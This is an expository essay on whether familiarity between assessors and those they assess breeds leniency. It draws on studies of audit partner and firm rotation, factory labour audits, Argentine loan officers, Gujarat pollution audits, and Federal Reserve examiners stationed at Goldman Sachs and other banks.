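Rotation rules provide a better test because they end a relationship on a fixed date, whether or not the client is happy. Since 2003, China has required listed companies to change their lead auditors every five years. Audit firms there have also had to report each listed client's pre-audit profits to the Ministry of Finance since 2006. These data are unusually useful because comparing them with the published profits shows when an auditor made the client change its figures.

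Lennox, Wu and Zhang, in *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?* (2014), used these records for 2006 to 2010. They reasoned that a change of lead auditor should not affect the accuracy of a client's draft accounts, so if adjustments became more common around a change, auditors were probably catching more errors. According to the accountants' professional body ACCA (2018), auditors adjusted profits in 75% of audits in a new lead auditor's first year and 77% in the outgoing one's last year, compared with 66% in years unaffected by rotation. Nearly twice as many adjustments lowered profits as raised them, and those that lowered profits did so by 16.2% on average.

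The rise in adjustments in the first year is consistent with a new auditor noticing things her predecessor had stopped seeing. But part of the rise may come from errors that had built up over several years. These can be corrected only once, so there would be fewer adjustments in the second year even if the new auditor stayed just as alert.

The rise in the outgoing lead auditor's last year is more surprising, because he had never been closer to the client. If closeness had made him unable to see the errors, this should have been his worst year. Lennox and colleagues attribute the improvement to a kind of peer review, in which the auditor knows that a colleague is about to go through his work and does not want her to find mistakes. Long-serving auditors could apparently find more when they had a reason to look. This fits both an auditor who had stopped checking a client he trusted and one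 who had knowingly let things pass. Zhang told ACCA that long relationships in China might "cultivate potential collusion", which would be corruption rather than familiarity bias.

Some lead auditors in China return to a former client after a two-year break. *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation* reports that these auditors tended to treat the client more favourably, judging by how often they qualified their opinions. This suggests that a relationship can survive a short break, although the auditors who returned were probably those who had got on best with the client to begin with. An article from CUHK Business School raises the related worry that a new lead auditor with close ties to their predecessor may be less willing to expose the predecessor's errors.

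### Five-year limits in the United States and Australia

American evidence on the five-year limit is weaker, because companies did not have to name their lead auditors until 2017. Biswas, Carey and Fu (2025), in *Do Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure Influence Accruals Quality*, review how researchers identified them without these disclosures. Laurion, Lawrence and Ryans found names in companies' correspondence with the financial regulator, and reported that companies discovered more past errors after a new lead auditor arrived. Kuang and colleagues traced 171 compulsory changes and found limited evidence that accounts were more likely to contain serious errors in the first years after a change. Both findings could be true, since a new lead auditor might find a predecessor's mistakes but miss more of the current ones.

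Gipper, Hail and Leuz had a much larger American sample, from the audit regulator's records for 2008 to 2014. They found that audit quality had no general link to rotation or to the lead auditor's tenure, though companies did announce more corrections in the first two years after a change. Big firms may have reduced the effect of rotation by having the new lead auditor shadow the old one before the handover. This preserves knowledge of the client, but the new auditor may also pick up the old one's opinion of it.

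The study by Biswas and colleagues is one of the most recent evaluations. Carey, who had reported the problem with long-serving lead auditors in 2006, co-wrote it. It covers 25,756 annual audits of Australian companies from 2004 to 2023, when the country limited lead auditors to five years with a client. Abnormal accruals did not change significantly after a compulsory change of lead auditor, or over the next five years.

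This result may mean that five years is too short for familiarity to do much harm, so that the rule prevents the problem Carey and Simnett found. Ryken, Radich and Fargher confirm in *Audit partner rotation* that the rule made long tenures significantly rarer. Alternatively, a lead auditor's familiarity may never have mattered much for accruals, which Carey and Simnett had not linked to long tenure. The new data can't show which explanation is right, because the rule has removed the long relationships one would need to study. Even five-year relationships are less common than one might expect, since 77% of the changes of lead auditor within a firm happened before the limit.

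The effect of rotation may also depend on how well the new auditor knows the client's industry. Arthur, Endrawes and Ho found in *Impact of partner change on audit quality* that a new lead auditor improved quality only when both she and her firm specialised in that industry.

### Changing the whole firm

Replacing the lead auditor leaves much of the relationship in place, because junior staff and managers do most of the work and may keep working on the client's audit. The European Commission similarly wrote in 2010 that even with regular changes of lead auditor "the threat of familiarity persists". Since 2016, the European Union has limited audit firms to ten years with a listed company, although member states can allow up to twenty if the company puts the audit out to tender.

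The United States also considered requiring companies to change auditors periodically, but decided against it. Congress left the requirement out of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and asked its audit office, the GAO, to study it. The GAO concluded that it might not be the most efficient way to improve audits. The American audit regulator raised the idea again in 2011. According to Weaver's *The Debate Continues Over Mandatory Auditor Rotation*, the regulator shelved it in 2013 after almost unanimous opposition from auditors, companies and directors. These groups knew the most about the costs, but the rule would also have ended their own working relationships.

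Lennox describes what happened in countries that tried compulsory rotation of audit firms earlier. Spain's nine-year limit can't show the effect of changing firms, because Spain adopted it in 1988 and dropped it in 1995, two years before it would have forced any company to change. Spain is still often cited because going-concern warnings did not change after the limit was dropped. In Italy, where rotation has been compulsory since 1975, there is some evidence that earnings quality was lower in a new audit firm's first three years.

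Harris and Whisenant found that earnings quality in Brazil and South Korea improved after those countries introduced mandatory rotation of audit firms. But when they looked at individual changes of firm, with Italy added to the sample, they found lower quality in the years just before and after a change. They concluded that the rule made auditors more independent, but that auditors' knowledge of the client was lost with each change. If they are right, an audit firm may become stricter well before the relationship ends, because it knows that it will end. However, the evidence for this conclusion is rather weak, because it pools two countries that differ in many other ways.

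The Australian data show a similar drawback in companies that chose to change audit firms. Biswas and colleagues found no improvement in the first year with a new firm, apparently because it needs about a year to learn the business, but accruals were significantly better from the second year on. Singer and Zhang's results suggest that the European limit may come rather late, since almost all the harm from long tenure in their data had happened by the tenth year.

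## Factory inspectors and loan officers: three field studies

Researchers who study company auditors rarely know the correct figures, so they have to infer leniency from indirect signs such as abnormal accruals. In three field studies of other assessors, researchers could check the reports against better evidence. At factories that supply foreign brands, different teams of auditors inspected the same site at different times. In Argentina, other banks rated one bank's borrowers in the same months as that bank did, and the borrowers later repaid or defaulted. In the Indian state of Gujarat, engineers went back to industrial plants and measured the pollution again.

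### Labour audits by familiar and unfamiliar auditors

Most large brands that buy clothes, toys or electronics from independent factories require those factories to follow a code of conduct on working conditions, and many hire an auditing company to check. Auditors visit the factory and record violations, such as child labour, pay below the minimum wage or blocked exits. An auditor who misses a violation can leave workers in danger. In 2012, a fire killed hundreds of people at a factory in Karachi whose working conditions auditors had certified only weeks before. Locked emergency exits had trapped some of them.

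For *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Short, Toffel and Hugill analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, conducted between 2004 and 2009 by one of the world's largest labour-auditing companies, which asked not to be named. They counted only the kinds of violation that the company said its auditors interpret the same way everywhere. The average audit recorded 6.5 of these. In about 15% of audits, at least one team member had audited the factory before. Those audits recorded 4% fewer violations, or about 6.2 instead of 6.5.

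Improvements at factories between visits could also explain why familiar auditors report fewer violations. A familiar auditor can't appear at a factory's first audit, which is when auditors find the most violations. On average, auditors found nearly one violation fewer at the second audit than at the first, 1.3 fewer at the third than at the second, and 0.6 fewer at the fourth than at the third. Anyone who simply compared familiar teams with new ones would therefore mistake much of this decline for an effect of familiarity.

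Short and colleagues dealt with this by comparing each factory with itself and separately estimating the usual drop at each successive audit. In effect, they compared a third audit by a team with a returning member to a third audit by an entirely new team, after allowing for how many violations each factory usually had. The result was similar when they left out first audits. The auditing company said it chose teams by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader, so factories probably weren't asking for auditors they got on with.

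These checks do not rule out one version of the rival explanation. Suppose an auditor cites a factory for unmarked aisles and missing first-aid supplies. The manager expects her back, so he paints the aisles, buys the supplies and changes nothing else. If she returns and checks the same things, she will find far fewer violations because the factory has fixed them. A new auditor might start with the toilets and the payroll, where nothing has changed. Short and colleagues expected returning auditors to concentrate on the problems they had highlighted before, and adjusting for a factory's average improvement does not remove this effect.

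Shorter audits could also explain the result. Several managers of auditing companies told the researchers that an auditor who already knows a factory and its staff can finish sooner, which makes the audit cheaper. She might then record less simply because she spent less time there. The study also cannot rule out that some factory managers grew comfortable enough with a returning auditor to offer a bribe.

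Nobody inspected the factories a second time to check the reports, so the study can't show which auditors were more accurate. A returning auditor may know that a door that looks locked opens from the inside, in which case her lower count is correct. The count also gives a locked exit the same weight as an unmarked aisle. The researchers recorded only whether anyone on the team had been there before, so the 4% figure doesn't show whether auditors miss more with each further visit, as one would expect if their sympathy for the factory kept growing.

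The study separates the effect of experience from the effect of familiarity with a factory. Teams with a longer-serving member recorded more violations, although each extra year of service added less than the one before. Earlier visits to the same factory reduced the number recorded. An auditing company could therefore send experienced inspectors to factories they have never visited and keep most of the benefit of their experience.

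Familiarity had a fairly small effect compared with other influences. Teams with a returning auditor recorded roughly one fewer violation for every three or four audits, which matters a great deal only if the missing violation is a serious one, such as a locked exit. Each extra training course taken by a team's best-trained member was associated with 0.14 more recorded violations, so about two courses would offset the effect of a familiar auditor. Audits recorded 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent, rather than the brand, paid for them. Teams of women recorded 6% more violations than teams of men.

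A good relationship with auditors may also make factories safer. In a separate working paper, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) found that suppliers improved more when the monitoring programme signalled a cooperative approach, especially if the auditors were also highly trained. However, this research also drew on audits, so a fall in recorded violations could mean that the factory has improved or that a friendly auditor has become less strict.

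### A bank that moved its loan officers every three years

The Argentine bank had a harder problem because its loan officers were partly reporting on their own work. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2010), in *Information and incentives inside the firm*, studied a multinational bank's division for lending to small and medium-sized firms. Each borrower had one loan officer, who recommended how much to lend and rated the firm's risk every month. Officers could choose a rating from 1, the lowest risk, to 3. Ratings of 4 and 5 were for firms already in default or foreclosure.

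The bank recommended that an officer keep a borrower for no more than three years. It didn't always follow this rule, but a relationship that reached 34 months had a 58% chance of ending within the next three months. Officers could therefore anticipate a likely handover, and its timing depended on when they had taken on the borrower, not on how the borrower was doing.

The working-paper version, Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008), describes records of 1,248 firms and 100 loan officers from December 1997 to December 2004. The main analysis stops at the end of 2001, because the central bank then withdrew access to other banks' ratings for more than a year. Until then, the researchers could compare the officer's rating of a firm with other banks' ratings of it in the same month. They could also check which firms defaulted the following year.

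The officers' ratings became more optimistic and less informative during the first two years with a borrower. By the end of the second year, a firm rated 2 was no more likely to default than a firm rated 1, once the researchers allowed for other banks' opinions. By the end of the third year, when a handover was close and officers had started to downgrade the weak firms, a firm rated 2 was 28 percentage points more likely to default than a firm rated 1.

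### Why an officer reports bad news before a successor arrives

An officer who arranged a loan is partly responsible for how it turns out. If the borrower gets into difficulty, her superiors may conclude that she is bad at choosing or managing borrowers. She can put off reporting the problem in case the firm recovers before anyone notices. Her successor did not arrange the loan, so he loses nothing by reporting the problem and shows that he is observant. If he exposes it, she looks bad at lending and at noticing trouble, but she can at least show that she noticed by reporting it first.

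The researchers set this out in a model, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose the bank thinks an officer is equally likely to be good or bad at her job. On average, 80% of a good officer's borrowers are sound, compared with 20% of a bad officer's. When a borrower is weak, a good officer notices 75% of the time and a bad one 25%.

If the officer reports a weak borrower, the bank can work out how likely she is to be good:

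(0.2 × 0.75) / (0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 43%

This is worse than the 50% she started with. If nobody else will examine the borrower and the bank expects officers to hide bad news, the bank learns nothing from her silence. She therefore keeps quiet and stays at 50%.

Now suppose a successor is about to take over, and the bank expects officers to report any trouble they have noticed. The successor is equally likely to be good or bad, so he has an even chance of noticing the problem. If she has said nothing and he reports it, the bank assumes that she missed it:

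(0.2 × 0.25) / (0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.75) = 8%

If he finds nothing either, her standing rises to about 62%, because the bank becomes more confident that the loan was sound. If she stays silent, her standing therefore averages 35%, which is worse than the 43% she gets by reporting the problem herself. The successor isn't responsible for the loan, and his standing would rise from 50% to 75% if he reported the problem.

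The officers' careers broadly fit this account. The researchers didn't know what officers earned, so they judged an officer's standing by the number and size of the loans she later managed. An officer who downgraded a firm in the third year went on to manage about 15% fewer firms. The damage to her career was several times as large when her successor downgraded the firm instead, and the successor's own career did not suffer. Few officers risked leaving a downgrade to their successor. Downgrades were about ten times as common in the six months before the likely handover date as in the six months after it.

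### Reputation, affection and bribery at the bank

Several results suggest that the officers were protecting their reputations. Officers became stricter with borrowers in the third year, though they were probably at least as fond of them as in the second. Officers in the oldest quarter, who were over 38, didn't show the pattern. Their reputations were better established, so they had less to lose, and it is hard to see why younger officers would have liked their borrowers more. The optimism was also stronger where the officer had arranged more new lending.

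Bribery fits the evidence less well. If borrowers had been paying for good ratings, the bank should have seen a late downgrade as a sign of honesty and rewarded the officer who made it. Instead, she went on to manage fewer loans.

The researchers also ruled out some simpler explanations. The bank's computer produced a separate rating from data such as financial statements and repayment history, and this rating did not become more informative before a handover. So the firms had not become easier to judge, and officers had probably not started collecting more information. The officers' own ratings became more informative even when the expected handover did not happen, so expecting one was enough.

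This suggests that many officers already knew about the bad news, or could easily have worked it out from the information they had. If they knew, their reports were biased but their private judgements were not. But an officer might have sincerely persuaded herself that a weak firm would recover, until she had to imagine how her successor would judge the firm. Ratings alone aren't enough to tell the two cases apart. The same doubt applies to the Chinese lead auditors who corrected more errors in their last year with a client.

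Closeness still contributed to the bias, because the officers became more responsible for a borrower the longer they worked together. An officer could blame any problem on her predecessor in the first few months, but two years later she would have been partly responsible if the borrower failed.

The study covers one division of one bank, and it can't show how officers would have behaved with a shorter limit or none at all. The prospect of a handover made ratings much better, yet the bank put up with two years of worsening ones. Hertzberg and colleagues suggest that frequent changes would have hurt the bank, because officers know things about borrowers that are hard to pass on, and they may not bother to learn them if they will soon leave.

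*Costs of Job Rotation* (Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri, 2020), a later study of compulsory loan officer rotation, found that rotation can seriously hurt performance when the relevant information is soft. A bank can verify hard information but not soft information, such as an officer's impression that a shop owner is honest. If a loan based on soft information goes wrong after a handover, the bank can't tell whether to blame the old officer or the new one, so both may put in less effort. Much of what a liaison officer knows about a militia is also soft, so the threat of a successor might restrain him less than it restrained the Argentine loan officers.

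### Pollution audits in Gujarat under the usual system

In Gujarat, money was probably the main source of the assessors' bias. The state's High Court set up a system of environmental audits in 1996 because government inspections were failing to control pollution. Each plant with high pollution potential had to hire and pay a certified auditor, who visited three times a year, measured its emissions and sent a report to the state's pollution regulator. A plant that disliked its auditor's readings could hire someone else the next year.

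Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that these third-party audits were often worthless. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees to carry out. At that price, many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported.

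The researchers measured the auditors' errors with back-checks, in which engineers from independent colleges returned to the plants unannounced and tested the same pollutants at the same places. Auditors had reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for particles in smoke, but the engineers found that 59% were above it. Auditors had put 73% of plants in a narrow band just under the limit, where the engineers found only 19%. Across all the pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit.

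Plants could have run more cleanly on days they expected the auditor, so some of the gap may reflect real changes in emissions. But this would hardly explain why so many readings fell just below the limit. Auditors also reported fewer very low readings than the back-checks found, which suggests that they were making up plausible numbers instead of measuring.

The old system already had safeguards. An audit firm could serve a plant for at most three years in a row, each team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and the regulator could take away the certificate of an auditor who filed false reports. The three-year limit would have broken up long friendships, but it did little good because the plant could choose each new auditor and decide what to pay, so the next auditor also needed the plant's business.

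### The new system and its results

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system and left the others under the old one. In the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so plants could not choose their own. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly and make a small profit. Engineers back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew their readings might be checked, but not when.

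In the second year, the researchers also linked pay to accuracy. They ranked the auditors by how far their readings differed from the back-checks and paid the more accurate half 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter received 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

Auditors in the new system falsely reported compliance in about 5% of readings, compared with about 29% in the old one, a drop of about 80%. Some audit firms worked in both systems in the same year, and the new system made the same firm report more truthfully. The improvement therefore didn't come from honest auditors volunteering for the new system while dishonest ones stayed in the old one.

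The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings varied) lower in the new group. The dirtiest plants made the largest reductions. They risked the most from an honest report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit and sometimes had a plant's electricity cut off.

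The new system greatly reduced false reporting but didn't end it. Auditors still put 39% of the readings for smoke particles just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks. J-PAL, a research centre that promotes experiments of this kind, slightly overstates the result in its summary by saying that the system eliminated the large bias in reporting.

### Why Gujarat can't separate familiarity from money

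Each plant in the new system lost any auditor it already knew and could no longer choose its auditor or set the fee. Auditors were also paid more and had to expect back-checks. Any of these changes could have made the reports more honest, but the experiment tested them only as a package. Duflo and colleagues have some evidence that paying for accuracy had a separate benefit in the second year, but it doesn't come from a randomized comparison.

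They had practical reasons for combining the measures. Without back-checks, an auditor could have pocketed the higher fee and still taken a bribe from the plant. If plants had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would have continued to win auditors business, even with some back-checks. Random assignment would have achieved little if the fee had been too low to pay for the measurements. These arguments are plausible, but they don't show how much each measure contributed.

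Familiarity probably explains little of the false reporting under the old system. An auditor who grows too fond of a plant manager may interpret a doubtful reading kindly, but fondness can't bias his judgment of a reading he never took. False reports also became much rarer once the same audit firms worked under different rules. At most, familiarity may have made it easier for an auditor and a plant to agree on a false report.

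A modified version of the experiment could measure the effect of familiarity. The regulator could keep central payment and back-checks for every plant, but randomly assign auditors either to the plants they audited last year or to new ones. If the returning auditors' readings were further below the back-checks, familiarity would be the likely reason, because all auditors would have the same pay and the same risk of detection. Back-checks would also resolve the main doubt about the labour audits by showing whether returning auditors miss violations or have fewer to find.

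### Which routes to error the studies support

The labour audit findings fit several of the five routes from closeness to a favourable error. A returning auditor may like the managers, identify with them, or generalise from ordinary dealings by assuming that what she saw last time is still typical. The last of these can happen without affection, and it fits the researchers' account of where returning auditors look. However, they did not measure what the auditors thought or felt, so the evidence for an effect of familiarity is stronger than the evidence for any particular explanation of it.

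The Argentine bank study provides good evidence that having a stake in a partner's success biases assessments. The loan officers' ratings became too favourable as their responsibility grew, and became more accurate when they had reason to fear a successor. Liking may also have played some part, but it doesn't explain the timing of these changes.

The Gujarat experiment doesn't directly support any of the five routes. The plants' control over auditors' fees worked rather like dependence on access, except that the plants could withhold income rather than information. The experiment is much better evidence about remedies. Independent assignment, central payment and back-checks together made reports far more accurate, even though the researchers kept many of the same audit firms.

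## Bank examiners stationed inside the banks they supervise

Bank examiners check whether a bank is sound and obeys the law. They work for public agencies, so unlike the pollution auditors in Gujarat, they don't need the bank to rehire them. But at the largest American banks, examiners have often had desks in the banks' offices, where they may see the same managers every week for years.

Three US agencies do most of this supervision. The Federal Reserve supervises the companies that own banks, mostly through its regional Reserve Banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, including some of the largest, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks. In 2017 the Federal Reserve had a special programme for supervising 13 very large financial firms, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the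 New York Fed) supervised nine of them.

### Why supervisors put examiners inside banks

Resident examiners can follow a large bank as it changes, while an examiner who visits once a year may not learn of a new risk until months after the bank has taken it on. The Government Accountability Office's *Large Bank Supervision* (2017) describes resident examiners' routine work as "continuous monitoring". The examiners meet regularly with managers, read the internal reports managers use to run the bank, and compare notes with other supervisors. They also formally examine particular businesses or controls.

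Resident examiners learn some things that would be hard to pick up on a visit. A visiting examiner can read the minutes of a bank's risk committee, but a resident may notice that traders ignore the committee. Over several months, she can learn which managers answer questions directly and which have to be asked repeatedly. Much of this comes from frequent contact and doesn't require a desk in the building, since a bank can send its reports to an office across the street.

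### David Beim's review of the New York Fed

David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University and former banker, had helped bring about this closer supervision. In 1997 the New York Fed hired him to study its examinations, and he recommended that examiners spend more time understanding banks' businesses and monitor the banks continuously instead of once a year. In 2009 the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, asked him back to find out why it had failed to see the financial crisis coming.

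According to the news organisation ProPublica, Beim worked with eight senior staff, interviewed dozens of employees and could ask anyone anything. He wrote a 27-page report that everyone expected to stay secret. Hardly anyone noticed when a commission investigating the crisis first made it public in 2011, among hundreds of other documents.

Several employees told Beim that supervisors had "paid excessive deference to banks" and so had looked less hard for problems and pursued them less forcefully. Examiners were afraid to contradict their bosses. Managers wanted consensus, so findings passed through several layers of discussion and tended to become milder in the process. Beim later said that officials had noticed risks building up before the crisis and had given long presentations about them, but that nobody ended these meetings by proposing what to do.

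Examiners known as relationship managers worked inside each bank and brought in risk specialists when a subject needed closer study. The specialists often felt that the relationship managers acted as gatekeepers to "their" banks. So a specialist who wanted to be tough on a bank had to get access through a colleague who needed to stay on good terms with it.

One supervisor told Beim, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officials asked Beim to remove the remark, and he refused. Three weeks is hardly long enough to form friendships with bankers, so if the supervisor was right, newcomers were probably picking up their attitude from the examiners already there. In that case, replacing examiners one at a time would not have changed the attitude much.

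Beim thought some of the deference came from a wish to stay on good terms with people one sees every day. His evidence for that cause is limited, because he interviewed people after a disaster, when they had reason to blame their managers, and he had no comparison group of examiners who worked at a distance. However, the interviews were for an internal report, and the employees were criticising their own institution, which makes it more likely that the deference was real.

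Beim recommended hiring expert examiners who would ask difficult questions, even if some of them had "disruptive personalities". He also recommended that managers rate their staff each year on qualities such as "willingness to contradict me". Dudley thanked him for the report, and Beim never heard from him about it again.

### Carmen Segarra and Goldman Sachs

The New York Fed reorganised its supervision and put more people inside the banks, where risk specialists now worked permanently. One of these specialists was Carmen Segarra, a lawyer who had helped banks comply with rules for more than 13 years. She joined on 31 October 2011 and was stationed at Goldman Sachs. Michael Silva led the New York Fed's team there. He had worked for the Fed since 1992 and had helped Beim with his review, but had never been an examiner.

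Segarra's main task was to decide whether Goldman had a firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest as of 1 November 2011. A bank has such a conflict if, for example, it advises a company on a sale while owning part of the buyer. ProPublica reported that her records show at least 15 meetings on the subject. In December a Goldman executive told the examiners that there was "no one policy per se". In April Segarra asked the executive responsible for managing conflicts whether the bank had a definition of one, and the executive said no. Two of the divisional policies that Goldman handed over dated only from December 2011.

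Segarra concluded that Goldman had no policy that met the Federal Reserve's guidance. She and another examiner say that the specialists stationed at other banks agreed when she presented her findings. But in May, while Segarra was off sick, one of the former relationship managers pointed out to Silva that the code of conduct on Goldman's website had a section on conflicts of interest. Silva wrote to Segarra that he was surprised, given how adamant she had been. Segarra thought the code fell far short of the guidance, which called for a bank-wide policy that included a way to assess and monitor conflicts. ProPublica showed the code to two experts who had worked as examiners in this field, and both said it would not qualify.

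Segarra secretly made about 46 hours of recordings of her colleagues. In one, Silva and his deputy spend 40 minutes trying to change her mind. Silva asks why they can't say that Goldman has "basic pieces of a policy" that it must dramatically improve. Segarra says she can't agree professionally, but would accept it if her superiors overruled her after she had submitted her findings. A week later Silva fired her, telling her that the New York Fed no longer trusted her not to put her own judgement before everyone else's.

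The New York Fed said it had fired Segarra entirely because of her performance, and rejected the allegations about the integrity of its supervision. Goldman said it had long had a comprehensive approach to conflicts, and that Segarra had applied for jobs there three times without success. She sued the New York Fed in 2013. The judge dismissed the case in 2014 because the facts did not fit the law she had sued under, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2015. Neither court decided whether the New York Fed had fired her for her finding.

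### Whether closeness made the Goldman team cautious

The recordings include a clearer example of dependence on access. On a Friday afternoon in January 2012, Goldman emailed its examiners about a deal with the Spanish bank Santander that closed that Sunday. Santander would transfer some shares in its Brazilian subsidiary to Goldman, which would hold them for a few years and then return them. This let Santander announce six months early that it had met new European capital requirements. One examiner compared the arrangement to "getting paid to watch a briefcase", and Silva said Goldman's fee was $40 million.

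Segarra found a clause that seemed to require Goldman to tell the New York Fed the terms and obtain its "no objection". When the examiners met Goldman, an executive said the clause was for Goldman's benefit and did not oblige it to get approval. The examiners let the matter drop. Afterwards, one of them worried that the team was being too tough and did not want to "discourage Goldman from disclosing these types of things".

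Banks must by law give the New York Fed the information it asks for, but examiners still depend on a bank's goodwill to learn what to ask about. Goldman had told the Fed about this deal before any examiner knew to ask. His worry makes sense because a bank that felt punished for volunteering information might wait for questions next time.

Silva is harder to describe as captured. He told his team he was extremely disappointed that Goldman's executives had at first balked in 2008 when regulators asked the big banks to contribute to a rescue of Lehman Brothers. He called the Santander deal "legal but shady" and wanted to keep the bankers nervous. The New York Fed's general counsel restrained him because he did not want Silva claiming powers the Fed did not have. Silva later said he had lost that argument largely because he had called the deal fraudulent, which made people stop taking him seriously.

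He feared that Segarra's wording would make him lose again. On this reading, he wanted a milder criticism that the lawyers would accept. Beim's description of watering down still fits, but much of the pressure came from people who did not sit with Goldman's staff.

Comparing Segarra with the rest of the team is a better test of closeness. She had only just arrived, had bosses outside the team, and had worked at other banks. She said the former relationship managers held rosy views of Goldman's compliance and disputed her notes of meetings. This resembles the disagreement between officer A and the Mossad's officers at the Phalangists' headquarters. But Segarra also differed from her colleagues in expertise and temperament. Some of them found her abrasive, while another examiner called her "a breath of fresh air". ProPublica contacted four of the former relationship managers on the team, but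 none gave their side.

### Time limits, distance and committees

The agencies responded to worries about capture partly by limiting how long an examiner stays with one bank. By 2017 the Reserve Banks had a policy of rotating the managers of supervisory teams every five years, and the OCC did the same with the lead examiners of its large banks. American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'* describes a gap in the FDIC's rotation policy. GAO found in 2024 that the agency rotated the examiners who led examinations but not its case managers, who could oversee the same large bank for years.

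When a supervisor changes an examination team, it can lose knowledge of the bank, as happened at JPMorgan Chase. In 2012 one of the bank's offices lost about $6 billion on complex trades (the "London Whale" losses). The Federal Reserve's inspector general reported in 2014 that New York Fed staff had identified risks in that office years earlier and planned to examine it, but never did. One reason was that the 2011 reorganisation had moved people who knew about the office to other work.

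The agencies also considered moving examiners out of the banks. Federal Reserve officials told GAO in 2017 that they were increasingly doing this, partly to make examiners less likely to adopt a bank's outlook. The OCC had planned a similar move after outside reviewers advised it in 2013 to reconsider resident examiners. American Banker's *Fed faulted for failing to do more to prevent regulatory capture* reported that a new Comptroller dropped the plan in December 2017.

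The Federal Reserve made larger changes to how it reached decisions. It began to use more "horizontal" examinations, in which one team studies the same subject, such as capital, at several banks. An examiner who has spent four years at one bank may not notice that its forecasts are unusually optimistic, but a team that has just read the forecasts of seven other banks can. The resident team also lost the final say on its bank's rating. It now recommended one to a committee of senior officials from Washington and the Reserve Banks, which could change it.

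This arrangement works only if the committee hears about disagreements within the resident team. Otherwise, a finding the team has already softened will look unanimous. The Federal Reserve therefore told teams to include a slide on dissenting views in their annual presentations, and in August 2017 it launched a separate programme for employees who disagreed with their managers.

GAO found that the Reserve Banks had put these ideas into practice unevenly. Internal reviewers could not tell how far teams in New York and Richmond had considered dissenting views, because the teams had not kept adequate records. Boston and San Francisco did better. In 2016 the inspector general found that some New York managers encouraged open discussion, while others forbade their staff to deal with the bank without them. Two employees told GAO the following year that these differences persisted. The Federal Reserve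 had no common manual for running the programme at the four Reserve Banks, though it was writing one, and it did not regularly check whether they were following its policies.

GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2019) was more critical of the OCC. The OCC did not require examiners to record internal deliberations or conversations with bankers that led to important decisions. To assess its risk of capture, it considered only how often examiners rotated and the tone of its press coverage. Press coverage is a poor measure because journalists usually learn about captured examiners only after a bank has failed or an employee has leaked recordings.

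The OCC also required examiners to delete drafts of important documents. GAO wanted it to keep them. According to American Banker's *OCC needs better processes for avoiding regulatory capture*, the OCC replied that early drafts might not be fully informed and served little purpose. Although a first draft can be wrong, comparing drafts is one of the few ways to see whether a finding was softened before it reached the bank, and who softened it. The OCC agreed with one of GAO's nine recommendations, disagreed with five and took no position on the other three.

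In both reports, GAO mainly examined whether the agencies had sensible policies and followed them. It did not test whether rotation or committees made examiners' ratings more accurate. For the OCC, its auditors interviewed 69 employees but read the files of only three examinations. Those files could reveal weak record-keeping but not how often examiners had been too lenient.

### Closer and more distant supervisors compared

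Economists have come nearer to measuring an effect of closeness by studying smaller banks. A state agency and a federal agency take turns examining many state-chartered American banks on a fixed schedule. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi compared the ratings that the two agencies gave the same bank, and found that federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners. Banks in trouble could not choose the more lenient examiner, because the schedule was set in advance.

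Banks also failed more often in states where the gap in leniency between state and federal supervisors was larger, which suggests that state leniency mattered. But closeness to the banks is not the only difference between state and federal agencies. The study found signs that state agencies had fewer resources and worried more about the local economy, and it found no support for the idea that examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. An official may judge a bank's condition correctly and still be lenient because the town needs its loans.

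Distance also seems to have drawbacks. In *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* (2021), Radhakrishnan Gopalan, Ankit Kalda and Asaf Manela found that after supervisors closed local field offices, the banks those offices had supervised paid out more cash, borrowed more relative to their capital, and became more likely to fail than similar banks nearby. The local offices had apparently restrained these banks more than they had indulged them. Both studies concern the distance between a bank and its supervisor's office or agency, so they can't show how several years at a desk inside a bank affect an examiner's judgement.

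The agencies could study that themselves. A five-year limit creates handovers on a known schedule, much like the one at the Argentine bank. If ratings drifted upwards during a manager's posting and dropped when a successor arrived, without a matching change in the bank's losses or capital, that would be good evidence of bias. Outsiders can't easily do this because the ratings are confidential.

### Silicon Valley Bank

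The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in California was a different test of the capture explanation, because examiners had found many of the bank's problems. The bank held the deposits of technology companies and had invested much of the money in long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. On 8 March 2023 it announced a loss of $1.8 billion on a sale of bonds. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

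Seven weeks after Silicon Valley Bank failed, the Federal Reserve published a review, led by its vice chair for supervision, Michael Barr, of how it had supervised the bank. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Examiners had criticised its plans for a sudden loss of deposits in 2021 and its board and risk management in 2022. They began to prepare an enforcement action that year but had not finished it when the bank collapsed.

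If familiarity had blinded the examiners, they would likely have found far fewer problems. They had also done much of their work remotely since the pandemic began, so they probably had less daily contact with bankers than Silva's team at Goldman. Critics pointed out that the bank's chief executive, Greg Becker, sat on the board of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which supervised his bank, but Reserve Bank directors have no role in supervision.

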